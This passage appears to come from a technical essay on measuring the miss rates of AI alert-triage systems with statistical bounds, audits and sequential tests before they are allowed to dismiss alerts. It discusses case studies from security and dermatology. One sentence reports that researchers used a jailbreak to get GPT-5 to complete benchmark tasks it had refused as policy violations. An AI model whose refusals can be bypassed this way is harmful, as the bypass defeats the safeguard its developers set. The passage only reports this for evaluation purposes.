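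A team testing an alert triage system could use the first two months of shadow mode to choose the thresholds and the third to measure the rates. Before looking at any results from the third month, it should write down the thresholds, the model version and the instructions, because a change to any of them can shift the scores. It should also choose a stricter target than it needs, to leave room for some deterioration.

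If the system fails in the third month, the team can use that month's alerts to find a better threshold. The team then needs a fourth month of alerts to measure how well the new threshold works.

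## Showing that the miss rate is close to zero

Suppose that with the new threshold, the system dismisses none of the 120 action-needed alerts in the invented fourth month. Its measured miss rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher, because a system that misses 1 percent of such alerts has about a 30 percent chance of missing none out of 120.

### The upper bound when there are no misses

If a system misses a share p of action-needed alerts, and each alert is independent of the others, it gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

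(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 120 alerts, this gives 2.5 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one miss in the test would have been more than 95 percent.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/n is a good approximation of the exact bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) did the same for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30. For a sample of 10, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

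A team can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make to the number of action-needed alerts it needs:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

With 120 action-needed alerts a month, as in the invented example, a team needs two and a half months without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1 percent, and just over two years to claim one below 0.1 percent. Showing that the system meets the cap of one miss a year suggested earlier would take three years without a miss at any alert volume, because a busier organisation collects evidence faster but also needs a lower miss rate to meet the cap. Few teams will wait that long, so most will have to use closed cases from earlier years or accept a weaker claim.

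Software may report a slightly higher bound than the formula gives. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95 percent interval leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. With no misses, the lower end is zero, so the upper end has 97.5 percent confidence. For 299 clean alerts, this upper end is 1.2 percent instead of 1.0. A team that wants it below 1 percent needs 368 clean alerts.

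Independence matters much more than this. Suppose 299 clean alerts come from only 12 incidents, and the system recognises either all of an incident's alerts or none. The test then contains 12 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 22 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Good systems often fail strict tests

A test that stops most bad systems can also stop good ones. A system that truly misses 0.5 percent of action-needed alerts is twice as good as a 1 percent limit requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 alerts without a miss. More alerts and a larger allowance of misses improve its chances:

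| Test for a miss rate below 1% | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if 0.5% | Passes if 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 alerts, no misses allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 alerts, at most 1 miss | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 1,940 alerts, at most 12 misses | 5% | 82% | almost 100% |

The no-miss test therefore makes sense only for a system whose miss rate is probably about a tenth of the limit. If a good system fails it, the team may waste months trying to fix a fault that isn't there, or start looking for reasons to ignore the miss. It is better to estimate the likely miss rate from a pilot sample, use that estimate to choose the test size, and write down the number of allowed misses before starting.

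### Intervals for samples with misses

When a test does find misses, the team needs a range of plausible miss rates. The "plus or minus" formula from opinion polls works badly for rare errors, and with no misses it gives a range from zero to zero. Two better methods are in common use.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning behind the zero-miss bound to samples that contain misses. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a sample would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing as few misses as were observed, and its lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing as many. The interval includes the true rate in at least 95 percent of samples, and often in more.

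The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually narrower:

(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here m is the measured miss rate, n is the number of action-needed alerts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval's coverage averages close to 95 percent but can fall below that for some miss rates, so Clopper-Pearson is safer for deciding what authority to give the system.

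Tsegai and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their rates. With that method, AIDA's 7 misses in 225 attack alerts give a range of 1.5 to 6.3 percent. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 1.3 to 6.3 percent. Both ranges are too narrow because the alerts are far from independent, with a single detection rule raising 187 of the 225 during one simulated attack. In the second recording, one miss in about 20 attack alerts gives a Clopper-Pearson range of 0.1 to 25 percent.

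The results for the rarer attack phases are weaker still. AIDA missed one of two alerts about an attacker gaining administrator rights, which is compatible with any miss rate from 1.3 to 98.7 percent. It missed all three alerts about scans for open services, which gives a range of 29 to 100 percent. If those three alerts were independent, they are enough to reject a claim of near-zero misses, although catching all three would not have been enough to support one.

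### Small samples in SIABench

SIABench, a test of how well language models investigate security incidents, includes 135 alerts, each with a recording of network traffic. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each alert was a true or false positive. The alerts came from two public collections of traffic, and the larger set had 50 true and 50 false alerts. The ranges below are Clopper-Pearson intervals calculated from the published counts.

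| Model, on the larger set | True alerts missed | Compatible miss rates | Accuracy on all 100 alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0 of 50 | 0 to 7.1% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 50 | 0.5 to 13.7% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3 of 50 | 1.3 to 16.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 50 | 5.8 to 26.7% | 75% |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy because it classified every false alert correctly, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet is the only model that missed no true alerts. The two models classified the same alerts and differed on only two of the true ones, which is too few to show that Claude is safer. If they were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, so both would favour Claude one time in four. By the one-sided formula, Claude's miss rate could still be nearly 6 percent, which is far too high for closing alerts unread.

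The smaller set had 30 false alerts and five true ones. Each of the four models missed one true alert, which is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent. The models recognised between 14 and 30 of the false alerts, so they clearly differ in ability, but five true alerts are too few to show whether their miss rates differ.

GPT-5 sometimes rejected SIABench tasks as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make it complete them. A company using GPT-5 without the jailbreak might see refusals that don't appear in these counts.

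### Checking every day and stopping at a good moment

The bounds above hold only if the team decides in advance how many alerts to test. Suppose a team tests 299 action-needed alerts as planned, finds one miss, and extends the test to 473 alerts, for which the table allows one miss. Either test alone would pass a system with a 1 percent miss rate at most 5 percent of the time, but with the option to extend, the system would pass 7.6 percent of the time. If the team would also extend to 628 alerts, allowing two misses, the figure rises to 9.3 percent. With unlimited extensions, the system would eventually pass.

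Restarting the count after each miss is worse. A team might believe it has fixed the cause and wait for 299 clean alerts in a row. If the fix did nothing and the system still misses 1 percent, a clean run that long will come after about 1,900 alerts on average, which takes 16 months at the invented volume. The team would then announce a miss rate below 1 percent despite having recorded about 19 misses.

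The team can safely check the results every day if stopping early always counts as failing the test. In a no-miss test, for example, the team can stop at the first miss without weakening the bound. Stopping because the results look good would weaken it.

Sequential tests allow a team to stop early for success as well. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible miss rates. Suppose the team regards 1 percent as unacceptable and 0.1 percent as good. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each action-needed alert:

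- If the system dismisses the alert, multiply the score by 10, because a miss is ten times as likely at a rate of 1 percent as at 0.1 percent.
- Otherwise, multiply the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.991.

The system passes when the score falls to 1/20 and fails when it reaches 20. However often the team looks, a system that misses 1 percent or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and one that misses 0.1 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of failing. In return, the team needs more alerts to pass a system than in a test of fixed length:

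| Misses so far | Alerts needed in a fixed test | Alerts needed in the sequential test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

A bad system usually fails quickly. Two misses within about the first 180 alerts are enough to end the test.

The team has to restart the test if it changes the model, the instructions or the threshold. It should also wait until the labels are final before updating the score. Analysts often confirm an escalated attack within hours but may not find a wrongly dismissed one until weeks later, so a running count of recent alerts tends to understate the misses.

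### When an upper bound is too pessimistic

An upper bound on the miss rate is the right figure to compare with a limit because it shows how high the rate could be, but it is a poor forecast. After 299 alerts without a miss, the upper bound is 1 percent. A team that used that bound to predict the next year's misses would expect about 14 among 1,440 action-needed alerts, when the likely number is much smaller.

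*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can do harm when people use the bound in later predictions or decisions. For example, a hospital that overestimates an AI's misses might keep a human process that misses more. The paper recommends Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with a prior (what the team believed about the miss rate before the test).

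The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when there are no misses. If the team starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, its estimate after 299 alerts without a miss is 1 in 301, or about five misses a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives 1 in 600, or between two and three misses a year. The paper therefore prefers a prior based on real knowledge, such as the results of similar systems.

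That advice is sound for planning but risky for approval, because a team that wants to launch its system can easily convince itself that an optimistic prior is justified. It makes sense to use the bound to decide whether the system meets the limit, and the Bayesian estimate to predict how many misses to prepare for.

Bounds also become too pessimistic when a team combines them, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. Suppose a test has four equally common groups of action-needed alerts, with 100 alerts and no misses in each. The bound for each group is 3 percent, and averaging the four bounds gives 3 percent overall. But if the miss rate really were 3 percent in every group, only about one test in 160,000 would have no misses in all four. Treating the 400 alerts as one sample gives an overall bound of 0.75 percent. The team should still report the group bounds,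 since the overall figure could hide a serious weakness in one group.

### Auditing the dismissed alerts

Everything so far assumes the team has a set of known action-needed alerts. Such a set can't include attacks or illnesses that nobody recognised. The only way to find those is to have people re-check some of the alerts the system dismissed.

Lawyers face the same problem when software sorts millions of documents for a court case. To check that it hasn't discarded relevant ones, they draw a random sample from the discarded pile and read it. This is called an elusion test because it estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The equivalent for alerts is the share of dismissed alerts that were wrongly dismissed.

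In the invented month, the system dismissed 9,087 alerts, seven of which needed action. An audit of 1,000 random dismissals would have a 44 percent chance of finding none of the seven. A clean audit is also weak evidence of a low miss rate, because even with 25 misses, the audit would have a 5 percent chance of finding none. People had already seen 113 action-needed alerts that month, so 25 misses would mean a miss rate of 25 ÷ 138, or 18 percent. If the auditors recognise only 90 percent of the action-needed alerts they read, they would have the same 5 percent chance of finding none with 28 misses.

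Stronger claims need much larger audits:

| Claim about the invented month | Misses the audit must rule out | Dismissals to audit, with none wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miss rate below 10% | 13 or more | about 1,870 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 6 or more | about 3,570 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 2 or more | about 7,060 |

To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent for a single month, the team would have to read more than three quarters of the dismissed alerts, which removes most of the benefit of automation. If the team spreads the audit over a year, it has to read about 1,750 dismissed alerts a month, because it then has to rule out 14 misses in the year instead of two in one month.

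The break-even limit of 1 wrong dismissal in 1,000 is somewhat easier to test. It allows nine misses in the month, and an audit of about 2,350 dismissals that found no misses would rule out ten or more. But the invented system, which meets the limit with seven misses, would have only a 12 percent chance of getting through that audit with none found.

An audit is more productive if it concentrates on dismissals that are more likely to be wrong. The table compares three ways to choose 1,000 dismissals to audit. It uses the scores from the example with invented thresholds, where the system dismisses every alert that scores below 30.

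| Invented month: 1,000 audited dismissals | Misses found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample of all 9,087 | 0.8 | 44% |
| All 584 with scores from 20 to 29, plus 416 others | 4.1 | 0% |
| All 195 low-confidence dismissals, plus 805 others | 5.2 | 0% |

The same amount of reading finds five or six times as many misses, and the team learns where the system is weak. The team could then send all low-confidence alerts to people, but that wouldn't prove that the remaining dismissals are safe. Even if all 805 of those that were audited were harmless, the rest could include up to 31 misses. The miss rate with low-confidence alerts going to people could then be as high as 21 percent, although the true figure is 1.7 percent.

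Testing the system on a few hundred confirmed attacks can show that it rarely misses attacks of those kinds. An audit isn't a practical way to establish such a low miss rate, but it can reveal kinds of attack that the confirmed cases don't include. A team should use both methods and investigate every miss that an audit finds.

### AACT's live results at Sophos

The security company Sophos has run such an audit on live traffic. Its system, AACT, closes alerts that it predicts analysts would not have added to an investigation. Turcotte and colleagues report that over six months and millions of alerts, AACT reduced the number shown to analysts by 61 percent, with a false negative rate of 1.36 percent. To measure that rate, AACT sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. This is much better than counting complaints, and few companies publish a comparable figure. But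 it is hard to tell exactly what the 1.36 percent measures.

Part of the difficulty is that a sample of would-be closures directly measures the share of closures that are wrong, not the miss rate. Elsewhere in the paper, the false negative rate is the miss rate, the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closes. To get that rate, the researchers would have had to combine the sample with the number of alerts that analysts did investigate, and the paper doesn't describe this step.

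A dataset in the same paper covers 1,202,868 alerts over six months. AACT closed 728,834 of them (also 61 percent), and analysts added 161,886 of the others to investigations.

| Possible meaning of 1.36% | Wrong closures in the dataset | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of alerts needing investigation that AACT closed | about 2,230 | 1.4% |
| Share of closed alerts that needed investigation | about 9,910 | 5.8% |

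The first meaning fits the paper's definition and is more likely. Turcotte and colleagues add that the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. In this dataset, that would be true with more than 86 clients under the first meaning and more than 381 under the second, so if the company has many clients, we can't use this figure to tell which meaning is correct.

The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers weighted their results. The sample gives every category of alert an equal share, however common it is. This helps find mistakes in rare categories, but the results must be weighted to describe all closures. An unweighted figure would be too high if AACT makes mistakes more often in rare categories, and too low if it makes them more often in common ones.

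It also doesn't give the sample size or a confidence interval. Three misses in 220 alerts and 136 in 10,000 are both miss rates of 1.36 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 3.9 percent for the first and 1.1 to 1.6 percent for the second.

Finally, the analysts may not have judged the sampled alerts independently. Sophos shows them AACT's threat score next to each alert, and the paper doesn't say whether Sophos hides the score for the audit.

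Sophos could resolve most of these doubts by publishing, for each category, how many alerts were closed, how many closures were audited and how many of those were found to be wrong. Without those counts, the 1.36 percent figure is encouraging but can't be compared with another system's miss rate.

The paper's offline evaluation has a related gap because it excluded the alerts that AACT had already closed. On the remaining alerts, a suitable threshold would remove another 34 percent with a false negative rate of 1.5 percent. The paper notes that the total reduction would be about 74 percent if the earlier closures were included, but the 1.5 percent doesn't apply to that total.

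### Misses per alert and misses per incident

Turcotte and colleagues also report that in all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert had produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly, so an analyst would still have had a chance to notice the event. They attribute both exceptions to analysts mislabelling alerts that AACT learned from.

The two cases are a minimum because they include only missed alerts that someone found, through the audit or a later report. An intrusion would not be counted if AACT closed all of its alerts, the audit sampled none of them and the client noticed nothing. The paper also doesn't give the total number of security events, so the two cases can't be turned into a rate.

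The incident miss rate is the share of incidents in which the system dismissed every alert. If an incident raises k alerts and the system misses each one independently with probability m, it misses the whole incident with probability m^k. At its miss rate of 5.8 percent per alert, the invented system would miss an incident with three alerts about once in 5,000 times. But this estimate is far too low if the alerts resemble one another, because whatever made the system dismiss the first will probably make it dismiss the others.

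Actual miss rates can be much higher than the formula predicts. In the study mentioned earlier, the LLM triaging alerts from a set of security detectors closed 36 to 53 percent of the attack alerts and missed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks entirely.

The incident miss rate can even be higher than the alert miss rate. Suppose the 120 action-needed alerts in the invented month came from 60 incidents, of which 40 raised one alert each and 20 raised four. The system dismissed seven of these alerts. If all seven came from the larger incidents, and at least one other alert from each incident reached a person, the incident miss rate would be zero. If each of the seven was the only alert from its incident, the incident miss rate would be 7 in 60, or 11.7 percent. The alert miss rate is 7 in 120, or 5.8 percent, in both cases.

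The incident miss rate is closer to the harm an organisation cares about, provided that the team counts an incident as caught only if an alert reached a person early enough to prevent the damage and led them to the real problem. For example, escalating an alert about a website scan may not help if the analyst closes it as routine and the system dismisses the later alert about stolen administrator rights.

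Some products now group related alerts into incidents before triage. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that AACT could score an incident by its highest-scoring alert, so that it would dismiss the incident only if every alert in it scored below the threshold. This should reduce missed incidents but would also send more harmless ones to people, since a single high score would escalate even a large group. Grouping could also cause misses if the software attaches a real attack's alert to the wrong incident.

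Counting incidents instead of alerts shrinks the sample. All 225 attack alerts in AIDA's main test came from one simulated attack, and AIDA escalated 218 of them, so it caught one incident out of one. By the zero-miss formula, that result is consistent with an incident miss rate of up to 95 percent. To show that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of incidents, a team needs to test it on 299 separate incidents without a miss, however many alerts each one raises.

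## Deciding what authority to grant and measuring after it is granted

A team can judge whether a measured miss rate is acceptable only by comparing it with a limit. It has to set that limit before seeing the results, because afterward it will be tempted to pick one the system meets.

### Writing the criteria before the shadow run

Before the run starts, the team should write down which actions the system might take, for which groups of alerts, and the highest error rate the team will accept for each. The document should also set the number of alerts needing action to collect, the number of misses allowed, the labelling method, and where uncertain and fallback alerts will go. Someone who neither built nor bought the system should keep the document.

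The team then freezes everything that can change a verdict, including the model version, the instructions, the search tools, the thresholds and any list of alerts to ignore. If the provider can update the model without notice, the team should ask for a dated version that stays fixed, because an update could make the system it launches different from the one it tested.

The run has to cover enough calendar time as well as enough alerts. Nights, holidays, month-ends and the days after big software updates bring different alerts and put different pressure on reviewers. A clinic that tests only in summer learns little about its winter messages. The team should also set the end date in advance.

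### The invented month against its limits

Suppose the team running the invented system set two limits before the month began. The system must miss fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that need action, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its dismissals may be wrong. The second limit follows from the break-even rule if a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, and it applies both to all dismissals and to dismissals of low-confidence alerts alone. The ranges are 95 percent Clopper-Pearson intervals.

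| Invented month | Errors | Compatible true rates | Limit | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Miss rate | 7 of 120 | 2.4 to 11.7% | 1% | Fails |
| Wrong dismissals, all | 7 of 9,087 | 0.03 to 0.16% | 0.1% | Not shown |
| Wrong dismissals, low-confidence | 5 of 195 | 0.8 to 5.9% | 0.1% | Fails |

The measured share of wrong dismissals, 0.08 percent, is below the limit. But a system with a true share of 0.16 percent could have produced the same results that month, so the team hasn't shown that this one meets the limit. Testing on more alerts might settle that. It is unlikely to bring the miss rate under its 1 percent limit, because the whole range of plausible values, from about 2 to 12 percent, is above that. The team therefore doesn't give the system authority to dismiss alerts.

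Sending all low-confidence dismissals to people cuts the misses from 7 to 2 of 120 and adds 195 reviews a month. It still doesn't meet the limit, because 2 misses in 120 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.9 percent. The team also chose this rule after seeing where the misses were, so it needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

The no-miss test on 299 action-needed alerts would take two and a half months. If the true miss rate under the new rule is 1.7 percent, as in the invented month, the system has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. The team should therefore find out why the system dismissed the other two alerts and fix the cause before starting a new test.

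### Deciding by action and by group

Refusing authority to dismiss doesn't mean that the system has to stay in shadow mode. The team can decide on each action separately:

| Possible authority in the invented month | Main risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Show analysts the verdict and reasons | Analysts adopt wrong verdicts | Grant after the shadow run |
| Put escalated alerts first in the queue | Seven dismissed action-needed alerts wait longer | Grant, with a maximum wait for every alert |
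| Dismiss low-confidence alerts | Five of 20 action-needed alerts missed | Refuse |
| Dismiss other alerts | Two misses, too few alerts to show a low rate | Refuse until a new test |
| Isolate a computer after each escalation | 416 of 515 actions unneeded | Refuse |

Reordering the queue provides a large part of the benefit at little risk. The 515 escalated alerts contain 99 of the 120 that needed action, so analysts who start with them reach 82.5 percent of the real problems after reading about 5 percent of the alerts. They still have to read the rest, so reordering reduces waiting time but doesn't reduce their workload.

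A team can also seek much narrower authority, such as over one noisy detection rule. Suppose a rule about backup software raises 2,000 alerts a month, and people label every one for two and a half months without finding any that needed action. The upper bound is then 1.2 action-needed alerts a month from that rule, or 1 percent of the 120 in the invented month. If the system had no other authority to dismiss alerts, it could dismiss everything the rule raises and stay within the miss-rate limit. With several such grants, their combined upper bounds would have to stay within the same 1 percent.

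### When action-needed alerts are scarce

A team with ten action-needed alerts a year would need 30 years to collect 299. If the system missed none of them in a year, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 26 percent.

A site can pool results with other sites. Thirty similar sites could finish the test in a year if they all run the same version of the system with the same settings and define "action-needed" the same way. Each site should still publish its own counts, since a system that fails at one site may pass when the results are combined. Closed cases from earlier years and staged incidents can add to the sample, although both tend to include the more obvious problems.

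Often the best decision is to give the system no authority to dismiss alerts. At the hypothetical base rate of 1.2 percent, if ten alerts a year need action, there are about 830 alerts in total, which take about 140 hours to review. Proving the system safe would take more work than it could save. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, the same ten would be among 100,000 alerts, and pooling would be worth the effort.

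### GitHub's filter for leaked credentials

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the code-hosting company decided what authority to grant an LLM. GitHub scans customers' code for passwords, tokens and keys that someone may have published by mistake. Many of the strings it flags are harmless, so it built an LLM-based filter to suppress the false alarms. If the filter suppresses a real credential, the developer may never learn of the leak.

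The team decided beforehand how much recall it would give up to reduce false positives. Recall here is the share of real credentials that still produce an alert, or one minus the miss rate. A version of the filter that lost more recall than that could not advance, however many false positives it removed. Cost, speed and reliability also had limits.

GitHub reran the evaluation after every meaningful change to the model, the prompt, the input or the surrounding software. It recorded the version of each and changed one major thing at a time, testing a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them. It also kept the distracting details of real code in the test, which exposed cases where the model judged a nearby value with a more suspicious name instead of the one the scanner had flagged.

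The filter eventually removed 95 percent of false positives on the test data while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub treated this result as a reason to begin a controlled online experiment, not as proof of how the filter would behave in live use.

The procedure is a good model, but outsiders can't judge the result because GitHub doesn't publish the recall, the limit on how far it may fall, or the number of real credentials in the test. The reduction in false positives isn't enough to judge by, since a filter that suppressed every alert would remove all of them. Limiting the fall in recall also lets losses accumulate. If each new version may lose one point compared with the last, five versions can lose five points. A fixed maximum miss rate prevents this.

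### DERM, from supervised to autonomous skin cancer triage

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. It sorts patients whom family doctors have referred urgently for suspected skin cancer, about 6 percent of whom turn out to have it. If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise, the case goes to a dermatologist. When a lesion might be one of several types, DERM reports the most dangerous, so doubtful cases go to a dermatologist. The radiation law that rules out autonomous X-ray reporting in England doesn't cover photographs.

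#### The supervised phase

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on DERM at two NHS trusts. The developers had set its thresholds to catch at least 95 percent of melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. A dermatologist working with Skin Analytics did a "second read" of every case that DERM marked for discharge.

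| Results at the two trusts | First version | Second version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges that the second reader overturned | 583 | 734 |
| Skin cancers found among those overturned | 12 | 0 |
| Melanomas that DERM labelled as melanoma | 165 of 173 | 76 of 76 |

Thomas and colleagues concluded that DERM could work without the second read. As a general rule, they suggested removing the second read once performance has met or exceeded the target for at least six months at two or more sites. The second version had just completed about six months at two sites. They derived the rule from this same experience, so DERM did not pass a criterion set in advance.

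Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) objected in a commentary with the same title. DERM had left a quarter of the patients unassessed, and many diagnoses were still pending. Between the two versions, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer had fallen from 15.9 to 8.0 percent at one trust and from 15.5 to 9.6 percent at the other. If the true share hadn't changed, about 460 cancers were missing from the later data, which contained 518. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the AI alone.

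In their *Response* (2024), Thomas and colleagues answered the first objection well. Most of the unassessed lesions were ones that DERM isn't meant to judge, such as ulcers, lesions too large for the lens, and lesions under hair or tattoos, and these went to dermatologists. On the second objection, they conceded that longer follow-up might reveal more missed cancers, but were reassured by the first version's results. Those results are weak reassurance, because the second version classified far more lesions as benign. The trial stopped counting missed cancers before the labels were final, which is especially risky if missed cancers take longer to confirm.

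#### NICE's conditions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its committee first proposed more research, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, but in May 2025 it approved DERM conditionally for three years. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) requires the company to collect further evidence and confirm every year that it is doing so. If it doesn't, NICE may change or withdraw the approval.

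The comparisons with doctors that NICE considered were small. In one study, DERM caught 94.0 percent of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0 percent. The uncertainty range for DERM's figure was 84.7 to 98.1 percent, so its miss rate could have been as high as about 15 percent. In another, DERM caught 96.0 percent and dermatologists who saw the patients caught 93.8 percent. NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but neither study had tested whether the two were equivalent. Small studies often miss real differences, so the decision depends heavily on its conditions.

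NICE's advisers estimated that a second read would raise the share of cancers caught from 95 to about 98 percent. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read saves about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments per 10,000 referrals. Those referrals would include about 600 cancers, of which DERM might assess three quarters. The second read would then catch about 13 more cancers, using roughly £4,400 and 67 appointments for each. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does. That harm varies widely, because many cancers grow slowly and some patients return when a lesion changes. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, found DERM accurate and safe but had limited data on the effects of missed cancers.

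NICE also varied DERM's authority by patient group. It requires a health professional to review cases involving black or brown skin, because skin cancer is rarer in these patients and few of them appear in the data. In the 2023 paper, only 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis, and just one was an invasive skin cancer. DERM referred it, but one correct referral is compatible with almost any miss rate. The requirement adds little work, since Skin Analytics says the extra reviews involve about 2 to 4 percent of patients.

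NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". That criterion is not measurable. A single hospital may see too few melanomas to estimate a miss rate, but it could at least set a maximum share of unusable photographs and wrongly included lesions. The British Association of Dermatologists disagreed with autonomous use and, in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until more evidence was available.

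#### After the second read

*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, has the best later figures, though everyone credited on it works for or with the manufacturer. It covers two years to November 2025 and includes 1,889 melanomas, all from cases with a second read. DERM caught 96.9 percent, with a range of 96.1 to 97.6 percent, so even the lower end exceeds its own 95 percent target. It would have failed a 1 percent limit on misses, since about 59 melanomas, or 3.1 percent, count as missed. Some of those patients may still have seen a dermatologist, because the poster doesn't define a miss and the 2023 paper counted a melanoma as missed if DERM labelled it as a different cancer.

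In July 2025, West Middlesex University Hospital began discharging patients with benign results without a dermatologist's review, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients managed this way at two hospitals. After exclusions, the AI discharged 31 percent of patients at one and 25 percent at the other. HealthDay describes false negatives as rare, without giving a rate, and says the researchers found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. But no clinician had reviewed the discharged patients, so a missed cancer could be found only if the patient came back or another doctor noticed it. Thomas, who presented the study, sits on Skin Analytics' Clinical Advisory Board, according to the company's *Autonomous AI*.

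The study estimated a 62 percent gain in clinical capacity compared with face-to-face appointments. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues looked at 24 NHS trusts and found no consistent improvement in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Results ranged from better to worse. A team should therefore also write down the benefit it expects and check for it afterwards, since any added risk is hard to justify without a benefit.

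In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would use DERM from the autumn. The company says DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This matches the poster's figure for the share of negative results that were correct, which means about 1 in 200 negative results was wrong. By the same measure, a program that called every lesion harmless would score about 89 percent on the poster's mix of cases.

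### Keeping labels after the system starts dismissing

The loss of labels affects any system with authority to dismiss alerts. Suppose a later version of the invented system passes its test and receives authority over all but low-confidence alerts. About 8,900 alerts a month would then close without a human decision.

To keep measuring errors, the team has to send people a random share of the alerts the software would otherwise close, as Sophos does with AACT. The software should draw this sample before it closes the alerts, and put the selected ones in the ordinary queue without its verdict. Analysts then judge them like any other alert, and if one turns out to be an attack, someone is already dealing with it.

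The table shows the chance that such an audit finds at least one miss in a month, if reviewers recognise every action-needed alert they read.

| Share re-checked | Reviews a month | 2 misses | 12 misses | 60 misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | about 180 | 4% | 22% | 70% |
| 5% | about 445 | 10% | 46% | 95% |
| 10% | about 890 | 19% | 72% | almost 100% |

A small audit will probably reveal within a month or two if the system starts missing half of all action-needed alerts, but it can't confirm that the miss rate is still below 1 percent. Even a single miss in the audit, though, is serious evidence that the rate is above 1 percent. A system at that limit misses 1.2 alerts a month, and a 2 percent audit would find one about every three and a half years, so a team that finds one in the first quarter shouldn't dismiss it as bad luck.

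Every week, the team can also replay a fixed set of alerts known to need action. This quickly exposes a faulty update, but it doesn't test how the system handles new kinds of attack or illness.

### Retraining on the system's own closures

Many systems learn from past alerts. If the software records every closed alert as harmless, the alerts that the system wrongly closed enter its training data as examples of harmless activity. In the invented month, this would happen to 5 of the 20 low-confidence alerts that needed action. The retrained system would be more likely to dismiss similar alerts, and those dismissals would also become training examples. The miss rate measured against these labels would be zero throughout.

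Meta describes the same danger in a system that classifies data fields so that privacy rules can apply to them. It warns that a classifier trained or checked on its own predictions can seem to improve while it drifts from the policy. Meta therefore keeps human-reviewed labels separate from the model's suggestions and tests changes only against the reviewed labels. It also hides any existing privacy label from the model so the model can't copy it.

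An alert triage team can train only on alerts that people have decided. Those are mostly escalated and uncertain alerts, so the team has to get easier cases from the random audit and weight each audited alert by the number of alerts it represents. An alert that a person closed was not necessarily a false alarm. GitHub points out that developers may close a correct credential alert because they have replaced the leaked credential or accepted the risk.

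### Suppression rules that nobody removes

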